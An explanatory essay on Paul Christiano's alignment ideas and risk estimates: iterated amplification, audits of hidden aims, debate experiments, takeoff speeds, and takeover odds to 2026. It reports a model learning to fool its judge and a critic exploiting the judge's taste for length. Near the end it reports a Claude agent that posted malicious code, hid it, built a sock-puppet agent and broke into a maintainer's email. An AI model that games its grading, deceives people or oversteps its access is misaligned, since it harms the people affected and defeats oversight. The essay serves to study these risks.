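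A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked about a bigger tree, with ten levels, ten subquestions per question and a day of thought for each person. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this much work might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers to information. The reader objected that one day is too short to become fluent in calculus.

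These replies make it plausible that amplification would help somewhat with many tasks. They do not show that the gains would continue round after round, and the gains might stop well before superhuman ability. Christiano himself suspected that a predictor trained to imitate a person consulting it would end up less capable than it could otherwise be. He thought a version trained to maximise the person's evaluation could probably keep up, but that training rewards gaming the evaluation more.

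The second objection is that errors compound, as in the 121-question tree. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes Christiano's two-part answer. Reliability amplification combines agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. Security amplification reduces the number of inputs, such as a weirdly compelling argument, that could make the whole group behave unpredictably. Well-meaning agents can also produce a bad result together. If one group decides to raise YouTube's revenue by getting more views, another might meet that goal by counting every view three times.

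Distillation could add small distortions of its own, and after 100 rounds little of what the person wanted might remain. Christiano would therefore train each model to be extremely cautious about whether it is helping, and to check with its overseers when it is unsure. He calls this corrigibility. He suspects corrigibility would reinforce itself, because a cautious agent would try to find its own faults. But he thinks models may be unable to learn it safely, or it may not last, and either would make him far more pessimistic about the whole approach.

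The third objection is that a distilled model may acquire aims of its own and hide them. Christiano replies that the new model is always weaker than the team that trains it, because each round of distillation loses part of the capability gained in amplification. The team can pick some of the model's actions at random, closely examine the reasoning behind them and punish any subversion severely. Tax authorities do something similar when they audit a few returns and impose heavy fines.

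An audit only deters a model if the auditors would understand what they found. The FAQ lists getting understandable descriptions of a model's reasoning as a major open problem, so it may not be enough for the auditors to be smarter than the model. According to AI Impacts, people at MIRI thought Christiano's proposals merely obscured the core difficulty of alignment, while he was not yet convinced that there was a deep core difficulty. The 2018 experiments could not settle this disagreement because their puzzles gave a model no reason to deceive.

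### Recent experiments

Experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how much AI help improves a weak judge. People answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, including mirror life. Judges who read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41% to 58% accuracy, while those who heard from a single AI adviser did not improve. Pooling several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. However, the researchers had chosen the judges so that about half began with the wrong general belief, and many were still wrong afterwards.

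Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model answered programming and logic problems and another criticised the answers for a weaker judge. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

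Models may not need to compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step, and the weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate. Stronger judges did about 3 to 4% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, so any conclusions from it should be tentative.

The earlier experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, but not what happens when a model trains against that judge for a long time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to fool it, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against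 each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew steadily longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but sometimes kept the critic from explaining its criticisms properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The results are encouraging evidence for AI-assisted supervision, but only indirect evidence for amplification, since no one split the problems into a tree of smaller ones.

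It is unclear whether any frontier developer uses iterated amplification, but Elasky and colleagues note that developers often train models on AI feedback, where one model scores another's answers. This simpler method also uses AI to help supply the training signal, without a step where a person splits up the question and combines the answers.

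## Christiano's odds for the long-term future

Christiano thinks the future can go well without humans continuing to make every decision. His 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours was partly about "how we'll hand the future off to AI", and he wants people to be able to change course as they do so. He explained how he came to this view in his second interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019). Six years earlier, he had thought an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it could do well enough by respecting people's short-term preferences, as long as it understood what it means for them to stay informed and in control. Such an AI might not know what kind of society people will want in a century, but it would tell them honestly what it was doing and let them stop it.

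People could lose that control in several ways, and Christiano gives separate odds for each. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even the US president could do no more to stop them than a private citizen could do to stop the US military. A takeover might or might not kill most people. Most people could also die without a takeover, in a war fought with new weapons. The broadest outcome is a future made irreversibly worse by any cause, which would include a permanent human dictatorship.

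### Reasons for hope in 2019

In August 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. This is not the same as a 10% chance of extinction, because the certain loss of a tenth of the future's value would count as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. The figure covered only failures of intent alignment, and he thought it should be higher if advanced AI came soon. He said he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again.

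He still considered 10% a lot. He guessed that good preparation could cut it to 5%, and that one more researcher could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement. That contribution would be worth one part in 20,000 of the value of the whole future, which he called a good deal.

Christiano was more hopeful than most alignment researchers because he saw several ways to escape disaster. He called them saving throws, after the dice rolls that let a character in a role-playing game survive an attack. There might be no serious problem. If there was one, developers might cope with it as they went along, or researchers might find a theoretical solution in advance. People might also decide not to build AI that would destroy everything they value. Finally, he thought even an unaligned AI probably wouldn't be that bad, though this contributed little to his estimate.

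Christiano put the odds that a real problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of solving it on paper at one in three or better. If, for illustration, coping along the way and refusing to build dangerous AI each have an even chance of working, the risk is roughly 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 11%. This treats the chances as independent, but Christiano said they are not, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous system anyway. On the other hand, a little success in several places might be enough.

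Researchers at MIRI were much more pessimistic. A common argument for pessimism is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are the right ones, so an AI is unlikely to end up with them. Christiano replied that only a tiny fraction of possible programs can do someone's taxes, yet programmers write tax software. A pessimist therefore has to explain why the search for a well-meaning AI would fail. He saw two serious reasons it might: people may be unable to tell a well-meaning system from one that is pretending, and they may have no test for whether an action was good. He thought these reasons made the probability of a real problem more than 50%, but well below 90%.

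He also thought MIRI was too confident that alignment was already known to be hard. In his experience, a cleanly stated problem about algorithms is usually either impossible or solvable with a reasonable amount of work. If alignment did prove very hard, he expected better evidence of this to appear and make people less willing to build dangerous systems. He was not yet convinced himself, so he wasn't surprised that MIRI had failed to convince others.

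This is a good argument against near-certain doom, but it offers little protection if the evidence comes late or companies ignore it. Christiano said he would change his mind if, for example, despite modest efforts to prevent it, an AI acted nice to win people's trust so that it could betray them later.

### Gradual or sudden takeoff

People will have more time to notice such evidence if AI improves gradually. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it probably would. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be extremely fast by historical standards, because the economy takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth.

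His main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system would already be very valuable, so companies would use it widely and the economy would speed up before the strongest systems arrived. One objection is that human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should leave fewer large gains for someone to find all at once.

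Yudkowsky disagreed with Christiano in a series of written discussions in 2021. He took human evolution as a sign that some abilities appear suddenly once the right pieces are in place, and he thought smooth trends are much easier to find afterwards than to predict. He also expected regulation to keep early AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine, so the economy might barely speed up before AI became too powerful for regulation to stop.

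Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions on which they clearly differed, but they did disagree about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This only modestly favors Yudkowsky's view, since his odds were only about twice as high. It is also better evidence about how fast AI improves at mathematics than about whether the economy will speed up first.

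### The 2023 estimates

Two of Christiano's most quoted figures come from an April 2023 interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and roughly even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. The figures differ because he was describing different events. He set these out separately later that month in *My views on “doom”*, where “powerful AI” means AI that can make human labour obsolete.

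| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 20% consists of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22%, so he thought about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. The 46% adds together the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that no one can undo. This broad category is probably what he meant by even odds of doom. The 22% combines 15% for takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for cases where that AI doesn't take over but builds smarter AI that eventually does. He warned readers not to treat any of the numbers as precise.

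Christiano's estimates of 10% in 2019 and 22% in 2023 can't be compared directly, because the first is an expected loss of the future's value and the second is the probability of a takeover. If a takeover destroyed half of that value on average, a 22% chance would mean an expected loss of 11%, almost the same as in 2019.

Later in 2023, Patel asked Christiano when powerful AI would arrive, which his earlier estimates that year had not covered. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around the sun that captures most of its energy. He was predicting when AI would be able to build the sphere, not when the sphere would be finished. Such an AI would be far beyond human level, so he could consistently expect AI to replace most human workers sooner.

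### The warnings of 2026

By September 2026, Christiano was putting the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, according to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He described these figures as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

His main reason was that AI may soon automate AI research. Once AI can do all of this research, each improvement gives developers more and better artificial researchers, which then find further improvements. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and experiments need a lot of computing power. Christiano thinks the evidence is very uncertain but suggests that the feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome both limits. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer,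 the design behind today's language models. He expected full automation to take anywhere from several months to several years. If it took only months, superintelligence might well arrive before the world economy had ever doubled in four years, which would probably make this a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition.

The next month, AI produced a surge of mathematical results. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these results helped change Christiano's view. In his second Hinton Lecture in Toronto, described in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI did the same for machine learning. Machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but AI companies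 are investing much more in automating it. He saw no evidence that AI progress would slow in the next four years.

In the first lecture on 9 November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did.

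The 50% risk doesn't contradict the 15% from September, because it applies only if no one slows down. Suppose there is a 40% chance that development continues at full speed, with a 50% risk of takeover, and a 60% chance that it slows, with a 10% risk. The overall risk is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. Only the 50% comes from Christiano. With a greater chance of a slowdown, the total could be 15%.

A week later he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. The headline of Constantin's article simplified this to about 10%. But Christiano's September figure of 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms, so it isn't clear how much his estimate rose. His timelines shortened much more clearly. He now gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence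 within a year if development did not slow, whereas in 2023 he had given only a 15% chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere by 2030.

Christiano also said in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wells's subtitle, that AI will probably kill most of us, is a stronger claim. AI could be a person's most likely cause of death even if the chance of dying from it were well below half, just as cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths.

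### Gaming the grades

Faster progress is dangerous only if the resulting systems work against people. Christiano thinks they might, because models are learning to game their grading. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that his example in Toronto came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into a maintainer's email.

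This incident comes fairly close to the evidence that Christiano said in 2019 would change his mind. The agent deceived people and created false social pressure on them, but it did so to finish a task it had been given. The incident does not show that the agent was behaving well in order to seize power later. It is stronger evidence that capable agents will treat people as obstacles than that they have long-term plans of their own.

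Most of the reasons for optimism from 2019 now look weaker. Incidents like this one make it harder to believe that there is no serious problem. Christiano once gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance. He now tells Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Better grading should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving themselves, which means relying on them just as they become hardest to check.

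People could still decide to slow down, but Christiano worries that poor security would make this difficult. If a company held back a dangerous system, someone might steal it or the methods behind it and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He therefore thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security. He told Patel that fixing it would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view.

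Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. That seems largely right, as he was already worried then about agents that maximise reward and competition that makes caution a disadvantage. In 2019, however, he thought there might be a long time to deal with both, and that AI progress up to then was consistent with either a short or a very long wait.

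Others expect a slower course. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are still too unreliable for a sudden takeover. Waymo spent more than a decade making its driverless cars dependable, starting on easy roads in sunny suburbs, whereas developers release language-model agents that can do a great deal but often fail. Skorburg expects the agents' reliability to catch up eventually, and worries more about the harm people will do by rebuilding their work around AI. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR reported, AI progress had doubled.

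Unreliability is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run large parts of the economy, but a weaker reason to doubt Christiano's scenario, which begins inside AI companies. An agent that fails at nine experiments out of ten can still speed up research if it costs little to run and its developers can tell which experiment succeeded. Christiano is far from certain about the timing. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year leaves a two-in-three chance that it takes longer, even if no one slows down.
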